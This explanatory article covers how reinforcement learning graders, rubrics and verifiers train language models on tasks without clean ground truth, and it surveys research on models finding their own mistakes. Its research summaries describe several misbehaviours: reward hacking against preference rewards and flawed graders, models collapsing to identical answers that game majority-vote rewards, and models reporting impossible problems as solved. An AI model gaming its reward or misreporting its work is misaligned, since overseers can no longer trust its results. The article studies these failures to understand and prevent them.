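# Human-written rubrics and verifiers for training AI on tasks without clean ground truth

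## How reinforcement learning depends on a grader

In reinforcement learning, a computer system produces an output, a grader gives it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward outputs more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, apply it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. In a year-end review quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards as the major new stage of training that emerged in 2025.

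Reinforcement learning works best where a computer program can do the grading, as in mathematics and programming. Most professional work, such as legal memos and slide decks, can't be graded reliably this way. One solution is for specialists to write a rubric, a list of criteria for what a good result must contain, and for a language model to grade outputs against it. Whether people have to write these graders or models can manage without human help is an open question, and the answer depends largely on what a grader does during training.

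### From a score to a change in the model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and draws each token at random from probabilities that it computes. The same question therefore produces different answers on different attempts, and reinforcement learning exploits that variety. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a version that many later papers build on, group-relative policy optimization or GRPO. "Policy" is the field's word for the model in training. One round of GRPO goes like this:

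1. The policy answers one question several times.
2. The grader gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. The algorithm changes the policy's internal weights so that the tokens of answers with positive advantages become more likely, and the tokens of answers with negative advantages less likely.

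In the basic version, every token of an answer gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a correct step or a mistaken one. Two mechanisms keep the policy from changing too abruptly. One limits how much credit a change in probability can receive in one round, and the other penalizes the policy for moving too far from an earlier copy of the model.

Suppose the policy answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one about -0.58. The standard deviation here is calculated by dividing by the group size, eight, as in the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025); dividing by seven would bring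 the advantages slightly closer to zero. If only one answer had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so training reinforces a right answer more strongly when right answers are rarer in the group.

If all eight answers fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) lists this among the weaknesses of GRPO, most visible on tasks that are much too easy or much too hard.

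Yao (2026), in *When Does Execution Feedback Transfer*, a Stanford student project, measured how often a very small model fails every try at a Countdown puzzle, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model had eight tries at each of 500 puzzles and solved 40.8 percent of them at least once. On the other 59.2 percent all eight tries failed, so a right-or-wrong reward gave the model nothing to learn from. Yao then trained the model briefly with a method related to GRPO. Success on a single try rose from 8.6 to 8.8 percent with right-or-wrong rewards, and to 12.0 percent with partial credit for near misses. But partial credit did not raise the share of puzzles solved at least once in eight tries. *DeepSeekMath* reports something similar for a larger model: training raised the accuracy of a majority vote over many answers, but not the share of problems that the model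 solved at least once. In both experiments the grader mostly reinforced good answers that the model could already produce occasionally.

The formula also makes advantages depend only on score differences within a group, so a grader that overscores every answer by the same amount doesn't change them. A grader that gives a careful answer and a careless one the same score doesn't train the policy to prefer the careful one, and a grader that scores the careless answer higher trains the policy to be careless.

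Training can improve qualities that the grader does not check directly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with rewards only for correct final answers and a prescribed format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The model also began to write longer answers, check its work, and start over, though none of these habits was directly rewarded. Presumably they spread because attempts that contained them were correct more often, so the grader rewarded them indirectly.

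Training R1-Zero required grading about 5.3 million answers, since each of its 10,400 steps used 32 questions with 16 answers each. An expert who spent ten minutes on each answer and worked 2,000 hours a year would need more than 440 years to grade them all. People can therefore shape the grading process, but they cannot mark every answer themselves. In a November 2025 essay, Karpathy sets three conditions for a task on which a model can practise. It must be possible to start over, to make many attempts efficiently, and to score each attempt by some automated process.

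### Programs, reward models and model judges

Ground truth is a settled fact about whether an output is right. It is clean when a mechanical check can establish it with little effort, for example by testing whether a sum equals 42. A verifier is anything that determines whether an output meets a requirement. A program verifier does this by running code, without any model's judgment.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, takes its reward from a program verifier. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models. R1-Zero is a simple example. For math problems, a rule compared the model's final answer, which had to appear in a fixed place, with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler and prepared test cases checked the model's code.

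The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses a learned reward model as the grader. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A neural network learns from many such picks to predict which answer people would prefer, then scores answers during training without human input. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, lists removing this stage and the cost of collecting comparisons among the benefits of RLVR. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a program verifier has no learned errors for the policy to exploit. The policy can still produce output that passes the check without being right, such as incorrect code that passes weak tests.

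DeepSeek's R1-Zero gave answers that were hard to read and mixed languages, and its training did little to improve its writing or its answers to open-ended questions. For the finished model, R1, the company therefore added a reward model for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. Another DeepSeek model, rather than people, supplied the preferences in those pairs, so the method can run with little human labour. But the company used such preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because using them for longer risked reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality does not.

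A model judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade outputs. Unlike a reward model, it doesn't first have to be trained on comparisons. It can give one overall grade, called a holistic score, or work through a rubric. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, object that holistic judges and reward models both reduce many aspects of quality to one coarse signal. A reward model's standard is also stored in its weights, where nobody can read it, while a rubric is written down. The judge still has to interpret the rubric, though, and *Judging the Judges* (October 2026) obtained meaningfully different policies by varying the judge while keeping the rubric fixed. Research on the later stages of training is nonetheless moving from program verifiers to model judges with weighted rubrics in fields where ground truth is undefined, according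 to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026).

### What a complete verifier makes possible

A mathematical proof from late 2026 shows how much a verifier can do when there is almost no gap between passing its check and being correct. In the programming language Lean, a human or AI writes a proof as code, and a program called the kernel checks every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's model.

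No person could have refereed that in the ordinary way. One day later, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They did so because the statement was the one already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted; dozens of people had compiled the code; two independent tools had matched the theorem proved against Mathlib's statement; and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran further checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he recorded that all 175,187 files compiled and that the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He was also writing a guide for human readers, which was still unfinished on 22 November, when it had reached 265 pages and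 rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

The properties that made the certification possible also make a proof checker an excellent source of reward, though the certification itself was not a training run. Checking a proof requires only computing time, and a persuasive style does not affect the verdict.

Even here people are needed, because Lean checks a proof against a formal statement and somebody has to make sure the statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also examines the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that does not state the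 paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. An expert can usually read a formal statement quickly, and the machine can then check any number of attempted proofs against it.

### A scale of checkability

The AI researcher Jason Wei has turned the dependence on graders into a rule of thumb. According to the "verifier's law" that Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes, AI becomes easier to train for a task in proportion to how verifiable the task is. Nobody has measured that proportion, so "law" is generous, but the ordering it predicts is useful. Five kinds of work, from the most checkable to the least:

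| Task | What a program can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof in Lean | Every step | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Code with tests | Whether the code runs and passes the tests | Cases that the tests miss; whether others can maintain the code |
| Medical answer | A match with an answer key, where one exists; a dose outside the permitted range | Whether the advice suits this patient and leaves out nothing urgent |
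| Legal memo | Whether the cited cases exist and the quotations match | Whether the reasoning holds; whether it overlooks an authority |
| Slide deck | Whether the file opens, the text fits and the figures match their source | Whether the deck makes its point to the people in the room |

A task's place on the scale has little to do with its difficulty. The Riemann hypothesis sits at the top, and mathematicians have failed to prove it for more than a century and a half. A slide deck sits lower, though a competent junior employee can produce a usable one in an afternoon.

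Preparation can make a task easier to check, as an answer key does for an exam and a test suite does for a programming exercise, but it may not make the task fully checkable. In Wei's example, the task is to name a Dutch soccer player. A list of famous players would help the grader, but a correct answer may well name someone who is not on it. A worried patient's question about a disease is harder to check than an exam question about the same disease, which is nearly as checkable as arithmetic when there is an answer key. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between tasks with a clear signal of correctness, which suit RLVR, and real-world reasoning, which tends to require judgment on several criteria at once.

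### Why ground truth goes missing

Tasks low on the scale lack clean ground truth for different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

Sometimes a right answer exists but is too expensive or slow to find. A diagnosis is right or wrong, but confirming it may take a biopsy or a year of waiting. A court may one day rule on a legal memo's interpretation of a contract. In such cases, developers can get ground truth by spending money or waiting, and they can also train on old cases whose outcomes they already know.

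Other tasks have many good answers. Two lawyers can write sound memos on the same facts with almost no sentences in common. If the answer key contains only one of these memos, a program that compares texts will give the other a low score, and more checking will not fix this. The grader needs requirements that any sound memo would meet, such as identifying the applicable limitation period.

The quality of other work depends on who reads it. A deck that suits a board of directors may annoy the engineers whose project it describes, and neither audience is mistaken. Such work has no correct grade until somebody specifies its audience. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) deals with a less obvious case, rewriting search queries. Whether a rewrite is good depends on regulatory nuance and one institution's own terminology, so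 only a specialist can judge it, and the judgment is a matter of degree.

A single task can combine all of this. The true diagnosis behind the patient's question is expensive to establish, the advice can be phrased in many acceptable ways, and the reader may not know what "benign" means.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) states that the usefulness of RLVR depends fundamentally on the existence of verifiable ground truth. DeepSeek reached the same limit with R1. It named writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to construct. Where it had no reliable signal, it used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

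### The argument for human-written graders

Gunjal and colleagues proposed using rubrics as the source of reward for tasks without clean ground truth, but this leaves open who has to write the rubrics. The argument that people have to write them rests on six premises. The first is almost a matter of arithmetic, but experiments could show that any of the other five is false.

1. Training improves only what the grader can rank. Qualities that the grader does not look at improve only if they travel with qualities that it rewards.
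2. Models do not reliably find their own faults. If they did, a policy could grade its own work, and an outside standard would add little.
3. Rewards that use no rubric either fall short on this kind of work or already contain human judgment, as a reward model does when it learns from people's comparisons.
4. A rubric makes expert judgment usable. A specialist writes the criteria once and a model judge applies them to any number of outputs. For this to work, specialists must be able to put what they value into words, and the judge must read those words roughly as they do.
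5. Models do not yet write equally good rubrics. This premise has a date on it, and could be true of one generation of models and false of the next.
6. The reward holds up under training. A policy that learns to score higher also does better work, and has not merely learned what the judge likes.

If all six hold, people have to supply the grader, as a program wherever a program can grade the task and as an expert-written rubric everywhere else.

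## Whether a model can find its own mistakes

The second premise, that models do not reliably find their own faults, combines three abilities, and a model can have one without the others. Suppose a model writes a legal memo that gives a limitation period of four years when the statute sets two. The model *notices* the fault if it concludes that the memo contains an error, *locates* it if it identifies the limitation period as wrong, and *repairs* it if it corrects the period and anything that depended on it.

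Noticing mistakes matters most for reinforcement learning, because a grader has to score good outputs above bad ones but doesn't have to explain why. Locating mistakes becomes important when the model has to revise its work or when the grader scores separate criteria. Grading doesn't involve repair, so a model that fixes every fault someone points out may still be useless at grading its own work.

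### Early experiments

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI on three separate tasks: judging whether an answer to a question contained a flaw, writing a critique that named one, and rewriting the answer in light of a critique. In one example, the question asked for the setting of a story about a king named Steve, and the answer placed it in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the setting is a video game, and the rewritten answer added Minecraft. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries and, unlike small models, could use the critiques to improve the summaries.

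OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) then compared how well a model notices flaws with how well it can point them out. The researchers picked the better of two model answers, first by the model's own estimate of whether each answer was flawed, and then by the severity of its written critiques, which a person checked for validity. On summaries, the model's estimate picked better answers than the critiques did. The paper interprets this as a sign that models know about some problems "that they can't or don't articulate", and adds that the gap did not appear to shrink in larger models.

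The gap depended on the task, however. Saunders and colleagues found it on a logic puzzle too, but on addition and a reading test the critiques did better than the estimates. They also describe how a model could mark an answer down without finding a flaw in it, by recognising the writing style of a worker whose summaries tend to be poor.

A model can repair a fault that it has not noticed. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured detection and correction separately in some older models. One, a version of Claude, detected only 10.1 percent of its errors but corrected 29.1 percent when it revised without help, presumably because it solved some problems afresh. When the researchers gave the model its own guess about where the error was, the share it corrected fell to 12.8 percent. But *AhaPro* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Tyen and colleagues in which supplying the correct location of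 an error improved correction. According to *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that search a long, unstructured chain of reasoning tend to place the error too late, so when they restart from that point they keep the step that caused it. Dividing the reasoning into separate steps helped models locate errors more accurately.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known negative result, which is about revision as a whole. Models answered a question, reviewed their answer, and answered again with access to the review. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school word problems fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 percent to 38.1 after one round, because the review often led it to switch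 from the right option to another that looked relevant.

Huang and colleagues attributed the gains from self-correction in earlier studies to the use of the answer key. Those studies had used the key to decide when to stop, so a model couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one. With the key, GPT-4 rose from 95.5 to 97.5 percent on the same word problems. The researchers also compared debate with majority voting, using nine responses for each. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds reached 83.0 percent, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2 percent.

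### Revising with and without a checklist

Those models are no longer used, and school arithmetic has clean ground truth. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 later models on a wider range of work. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 domains. Nearly half are in mathematics and statistics. The rest include 142 problems in law and 185 in the humanities and social sciences, some of them essay questions from the California bar exam and from South Korean universities.

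Each problem comes with a checklist of yes-or-no items, 9.9 on average. Some of the institutions that set the exams had written their own checklists. For most problems, language models drafted the checklist from a reference answer, and the researchers revised it. Six experts with doctorates reviewed a sample of 854 items and judged 96.1 percent of them appropriate.

A model first answers the problem, then has four chances to revise, which makes five turns. After each turn GPT-4.1 grades the answer against the checklist. The main score is strict: an answer passes only if it satisfies every item, and the score is the percentage of problems passed. The researchers varied how much help the model got with its revisions:

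- **Unaided.** The prompt tells the model to keep improving its answer, or to stop if nothing is left to improve.
- **Criteria shown.** The model sees the whole checklist but not which items its answer failed.
- **Failed items named.** After each turn the model receives the items that it failed, reworded as instructions.

The table gives the strict score for five of the models. Lee and colleagues report the middle condition for only two.

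| Model | First answer | Turn 5, unaided | Turn 5, criteria shown | Turn 5, failed items named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | not reported | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | not reported | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | not reported | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |

Without help, the 34 models barely improved their scores by revising, and changes over five turns ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 2.6. When told which items they had failed, most of the large models scored above 90, but small models could not use this help, and Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30.1.

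The strict score makes first answers look worse than they were. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first answers satisfied 72.5 percent of all checklist items, so a typical failed answer was missing only a few. But unaided revision did not reliably raise this share. By the fifth turn, Gemini's had slipped to 71.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.1's had barely changed, though GPT-5's had risen from 53.4 to 58.6 percent.

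In another test, the researchers revealed only half of each checklist. Models fixed the problems covered by the revealed items but left most of those covered by the hidden items, so learning some of the requirements did not lead them to infer the others.

Models also tended to stop revising at the third or fourth turn, while most of their answers still failed. More turns would probably not have helped much, since the models that went on longest tended to have lower scores. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning shrank by 69.7 percent after the first turn, and much of what remained was the model approving its existing answer. Its answers got worse between the second and third turns, when 19.1 percent of checklist items went from satisfied to unsatisfied and only 8.1 percent went the other way.

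Some models did improve their own answers, although the averages don't show it. On the law problems, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points unaided, or about eleven more problems passed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, or about seven. GPT-5 revised poorly in law but did better in mathematics and statistics. Claude Sonnet 4 improved by 13.4 points over several turns on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, but that is only about four of its 30 problems. The law result is a problem for the argument that people must supply the grader, because a bar-exam essay is the kind of work that no program can grade.

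### How much of the gain comes from seeing the criteria

Lee and colleagues conclude that models can refine their work but struggle to identify what needs fixing. The contrast in the table is very large, but it reflects more than the difficulty of finding mistakes, because the same checklist guides the revision and scores it. Some items contain the answer. In one biology problem, the model must pick the three correct combinations of species and traits from a list of eight, and one checklist item is whether the response picks 1, 4 and 8. A model told that it failed this item can correct its answer without finding the mistake itself or knowing any biology.

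Essay checklists rarely contain a complete answer, but they show which points the examiners wanted, some of which the question may not have mentioned. A student who leaves out an unmentioned point has not overlooked an error in the ordinary sense, and would not discover the omission by rereading. Huang and colleagues found an extreme case of this in 2023. A published method had raised a model's score on a constrained-writing test from 44.0 to 67.0 by having the model correct itself, but the correction prompt described the task more fully than the original prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put the full description into the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

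The middle column of the table allows a rough division of the gain, and for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, most of it came from seeing the criteria. Gemini ended 63.4 points higher when told which criteria it had failed than it did unaided. Showing it the criteria without any verdict on its answer produced 44.5 of those points. The other 18.9 came from learning which criteria it had failed, including some from having GPT-4.1 recheck its work after every turn. For Llama, the split is 43.6 and 21.5.

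This weakens the second premise as stated, because models often seem unable to find faults when they actually lack the grader's criteria. The case for a written standard is no weaker, since access to one adds more than forty points to a model's score. The result doesn't settle who has to write the standard. Language models drafted most of these checklists, but they had reference answers to work from.

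The judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with human annotators on 90 percent of the verdicts the researchers sampled. If its errors were independent, about two thirds of ten-item checklists would contain at least one wrong verdict. These errors hardly matter for a jump of sixty points, but they are a reason not to make much of an unaided gain or loss of one or two points.

### Models of 2026

The newest models in that benchmark date from 2025. Later models have done clearly better in tests, especially when they can try out their work.

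In mathematics, too, models can reject an invalid proof without correctly identifying its error. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 undergraduate- and doctoral-level proofs written by language models, and experts marked the errors in each. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3 percent of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1 percent when it also had to identify the error correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 37.9 percent, and 35.0 percent with the error correctly identified. Part of the difference between the models is that GPT-5.5 was stricter overall, accepting 78.9 percent of the valid proofs while Claude accepted 96.4 percent. The test probably makes noticing errors look harder than it is on an average proof, because the researchers picked proofs that were hard for an automatic checker to judge, and most were other models' work.

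A model may find it even harder to judge its own work. *PROVE* (2026) had several models check answers to questions about medical images. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a checker ranks a randomly chosen faulty answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Checkers scored 0.821 on other models' answers and 0.726 on their own. The best checker, GPT-5.4, scored 0.801 on its own answers, while Claude, Gemini and Qwen each scored about 0.65. A writer and checker with the same weights are likely to share misconceptions, which is one reason some deployed products use a separate grader.

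In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on software. Three models from late 2025 and early 2026 wrote patches for 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of each model then estimated whether that model's patches worked. The copy could read the code but not run it.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
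|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The near-chance ranking is a more serious problem for using these models as graders than their overconfidence, because GRPO ignores overscoring that is equal for every answer. The comparison is inexact, since the study ranks patches for different tasks and GRPO compares attempts at the same task. Seeing the patch did not seem to help the models rank. All three did slightly better when they predicted success beforehand from the task description and the unmodified code, although with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. Seeing a plausible-looking patch apparently made the models more confident that it was correct.

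When Kaddour and colleagues told the models to hunt for bugs before giving an estimate, the share of failed patches that got a confident pass fell from 72 to 45 percent. Gemini and Claude also became somewhat better at ranking good patches above bad ones. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad patches, so it got no better at telling them apart.

Results look much better when the model can run commands. A terminal agent is a language model that types commands into a computer and reads the output. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten of them in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* They found when an agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the computer's state at that moment, and ran the official tests on it, so they could compare the results with the agent's own check.

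The agents checked their work 99.5 percent of the time. They detected 61.4 percent of the wrong solutions and repaired 49.4 percent of those they detected. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong in 92.7 percent of cases, but only 51.5 percent of the solutions that passed were right. Even so, accuracy rose by 25.4 points on average between the first complete solution and the last, and by at least 14.6 points for every agent. No model improved nearly as much when it revised essays unaided.

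In one example, an agent writes a script that waits for a database to start. Before finishing, the agent tests the script with an address that includes a port number. The database program reports that no database of that name exists, which shows that the script misread the address. The agent chose the test, but the evidence of the mistake came from outside the model. A model that gets the limitation period wrong in a legal memo receives no such error message.

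In *CLI-Universe* (2026), the largest class of failures for four leading models was checking their work poorly or not at all, which accounted for between 47 and 60 percent of failures. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly checked too weakly, while GPT-5.3-Codex tended to skip the check. The agents typically made a plausible attempt but stopped without properly confirming that it had worked.

Documentation can also serve as outside evidence. In *RubricRefine* (2026), a model writes a list of checks from the manuals of the software tools it must use, then revises its code against the list before running anything. This beat free-form self-critique on every model tested. When the manuals were wrong, the method made results worse because the model changed correct code to match a false description.

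A model that notices a fault may still not report it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) gave models 30 engineering problems with a built-in flaw. GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of them and Claude Opus 4.8 only 7, although Claude had solved slightly more of the ordinary problems. In a second round, adding an answer field for marking a problem as flawed raised the rejection rate for three of four models. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5, pointed out the flaw and then usually solved a corrected version, though the second round did not reproduce the gap between the two Opus versions. The flaws were in the tasks, not the models' own work, but a model grading its own work would face the same difficulty if it had no natural place to record a doubt.

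All these tests start from a finished answer, which puts models at a disadvantage. Current models reason at length before they answer and correct themselves as they go. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that 22 to 35 percent of reasoning models' self-corrections began from doubt alone, before any error was visible. Many of those doubts were about correct steps. Still, by the time an answer is finished, the model has already caught the mistakes it finds easy to catch, so a test of self-refinement counts only the ones that remain.

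### Training a model to find its mistakes

Poor fault-finding might be a lack of training rather than a fixed limit. The strongest evidence for this comes from Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. They start from the observation that a model which can't find the flaw in an attempted solution often can when it has a correct solution beside it, because comparing two solutions is easier than solving the problem. They use this to make a model its own teacher:

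1. A generator, the model that solves problems, attempts one.
2. A teacher sees the problem, the attempt and the reference solution. It accepts or rejects the attempt and writes feedback.
3. A student, which is the same model without the reference solution, judges the same attempt.
4. Training moves the student's word-by-word probabilities towards the teacher's, on feedback that the student itself has written.
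5. The student also earns a reward whenever its verdict agrees with the known answer.

Training minimises L = L_OPD + λ · L_RL. The on-policy distillation (OPD) term, L_OPD, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. L_RL falls as the student's verdicts become more accurate, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. After training, the student verifies attempts without a reference solution. It either accepts an attempt or returns it with comments for the generator to try again, for up to twenty rounds.

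On the hardest science questions, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 1.5 percent without verification, 2.1 percent when it checked its own work without being trained to, and 21.0 percent with the trained verifier. A model thirty times its size scored 8.0 percent. On somewhat easier science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 11.5 percent without verification, 11.4 percent with untrained checking, and 42.4 percent with the trained verifier. In mathematics, the trained verifier at best roughly doubled accuracy, to 5.5 percent on problems the model had failed in all 32 trial attempts.

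Wu and Raghunathan also studied detecting a mistake separately from locating it. Training the verifier only to give correct verdicts helped little. In another experiment, they supplied perfect verdicts and varied the comments. Compared with a simple notice that the solution appeared incorrect, comments from an untrained verifier raised accuracy on hard mathematics problems by 5.2 points, and comments from a trained one raised it by a further 3.2. Locating a mistake therefore helps beyond detecting that one exists. An untrained verifier also approved more solutions over successive rounds while accuracy stayed flat, which is a reason for caution about using a model's own verdicts as reward.

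Nobody had to write or grade feedback for this, which counts against the idea that only people can teach a model to criticise. But the training used two kinds of outside information, a reference solution for the teacher and a known answer for scoring the student's verdicts. In one of the paper's comparisons, the researchers trained the generator inside the loop of attempts and comments and rewarded it when its final answer was right. Ordinary reinforcement learning had stalled at 30.4 percent after twenty rounds of revision. The figure rose to 43.3 percent with the trained verifier's comments. It reached 39.4 percent with the model's own untrained comments and no reference solution at any stage, so an answer key alone produced about 70 percent of the gain.

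Other successful verifiers have relied on outside information too. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a model practises judging its own answers, and a program scores each judgment by comparing the answer with a reference. Kong and colleagues trained a proof checker on about 2,000 expert annotations, and it outperformed GPT-5.5, a far stronger general model, on proofs that neither had seen. Luo and colleagues had a stronger model take over once a weaker one reached its first complete solution, kept only the runs that passed the official tests, and trained the weaker model on them. This training raised the weaker model's success rate by 9.7 to 16.9 points, depending on the model's size.

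Wu and Raghunathan leave for future research whether this carries over to open-ended work. For a legal memo, an expert's memo could replace the reference solution, and a teacher that saw it might well notice that the model's memo omits a limitation period. The teacher might also reject a sound memo that took a different approach. In mathematics, training against the known answer catches many such false alarms, because a verifier loses reward when it rejects a correct answer. A memo has no known answer, so somebody would have to provide another way to check the verifier's verdicts.

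## Rewards that use no rubric

The third premise concerns alternatives to rubrics. If some other reward could train a model to write sound legal memos without any expert's judgment, nobody would need to write criteria for them. These alternatives differ mainly in where their information comes from. Some use only the model's own outputs, while others use outside information, such as people's comparisons, a reference answer or a measured real-world result.

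### The generation-verification gap

A model can learn from grading its own answers only if the grades contain information the model did not already use to produce the answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring this with the *generation-verification gap*. A model produces many answers, a judge discards some, and the gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all the answers.

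Suppose a policy gets 60 of 100 answers right. A lenient judge passes 90 percent of the right answers and 80 percent of the wrong ones, leaving 54 right and 32 wrong. Of the answers that pass, 63 percent are right, so the gap between them and the policy's original 60 percent is 3 points. A strict judge also passes 90 percent of the right answers but only 20 percent of the wrong ones, leaving 54 right and 8 wrong. That makes 87 percent right, a gap of 27 points. If a judge passes right and wrong answers equally often, the gap is zero.

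*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how such judges affect GRPO training. The effect depends on J, the judge's pass rate for right answers minus its pass rate for wrong ones, which is 0.1 for the lenient judge and 0.7 for the strict one. On average, a right answer's advantage exceeds a wrong answer's by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example, this gap is about 0.29 for the lenient judge and 1.44 for the strict one, so the lenient judge still pushes the policy in the right direction, but only a fifth as hard. At J = 0 the policy learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers. Rad and colleagues confirmed the turning point at J = 0 by corrupting the rewards of a small model that was learning to write Python.

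This arithmetic assumes that the judge errs at random. If the errors follow a pattern, the policy can learn it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty graders and concludes that the rate of errors matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce them. In one experiment it describes, a grader for arithmetic also accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. It also describes a judge that rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a strong model's. With the strong model, that judge was slightly more lenient than the lenient judge in the example.

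Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from 2024 and earlier. With nearly every method of judging, the smallest models had no gap. Larger models had larger gaps, relative to the room they had left to improve. But when models trained repeatedly on answers they had approved, the gap shrank to zero within a few rounds, as fast in large models as in small ones.

The gap also depends on what the judge has to check. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap. A computational gap exists where a solution is hard to find but easy to test, as in many puzzles. An aesthetic gap exists where a model prefers a stronger model's writing to its own but can't match it. Nobody can score such preferences objectively. A factual gap exists where a model recognises a fact that it can't recall. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented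 facts, and the models consistently learned to recognise them before they could state them.

When the researchers then changed a fact, the models stated the new version but accepted both versions. A model that has learned that an amendment cut a limitation period from four years to two might therefore write a memo with the correct period but still approve one that gives the old period.

### Majority vote

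The simplest reward without outside information comes from a vote among the policy's own answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this procedure:

1. The policy answers a mathematics problem 32 times.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one.
3. Every answer that matches the most common one earns 1, and every other answer earns 0.
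4. Reinforcement learning proceeds as if the most common answer were the answer key.

This works at first because correct answers match one another, while wrong answers vary. The rewards can be more accurate than the majority answers they are based on, because a wrong answer that differs from a wrong majority still correctly gets a 0. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37 percent of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92 percent of the rewards were.

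Shafayat and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on three sets of problems. On two of them, training with voting did about as well as training with the answer key when the model was tested on contests it had not trained on. On the third, a set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the level that training with the answer key eventually reached, and then fell. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question, which earned full reward because identical answers always agree.

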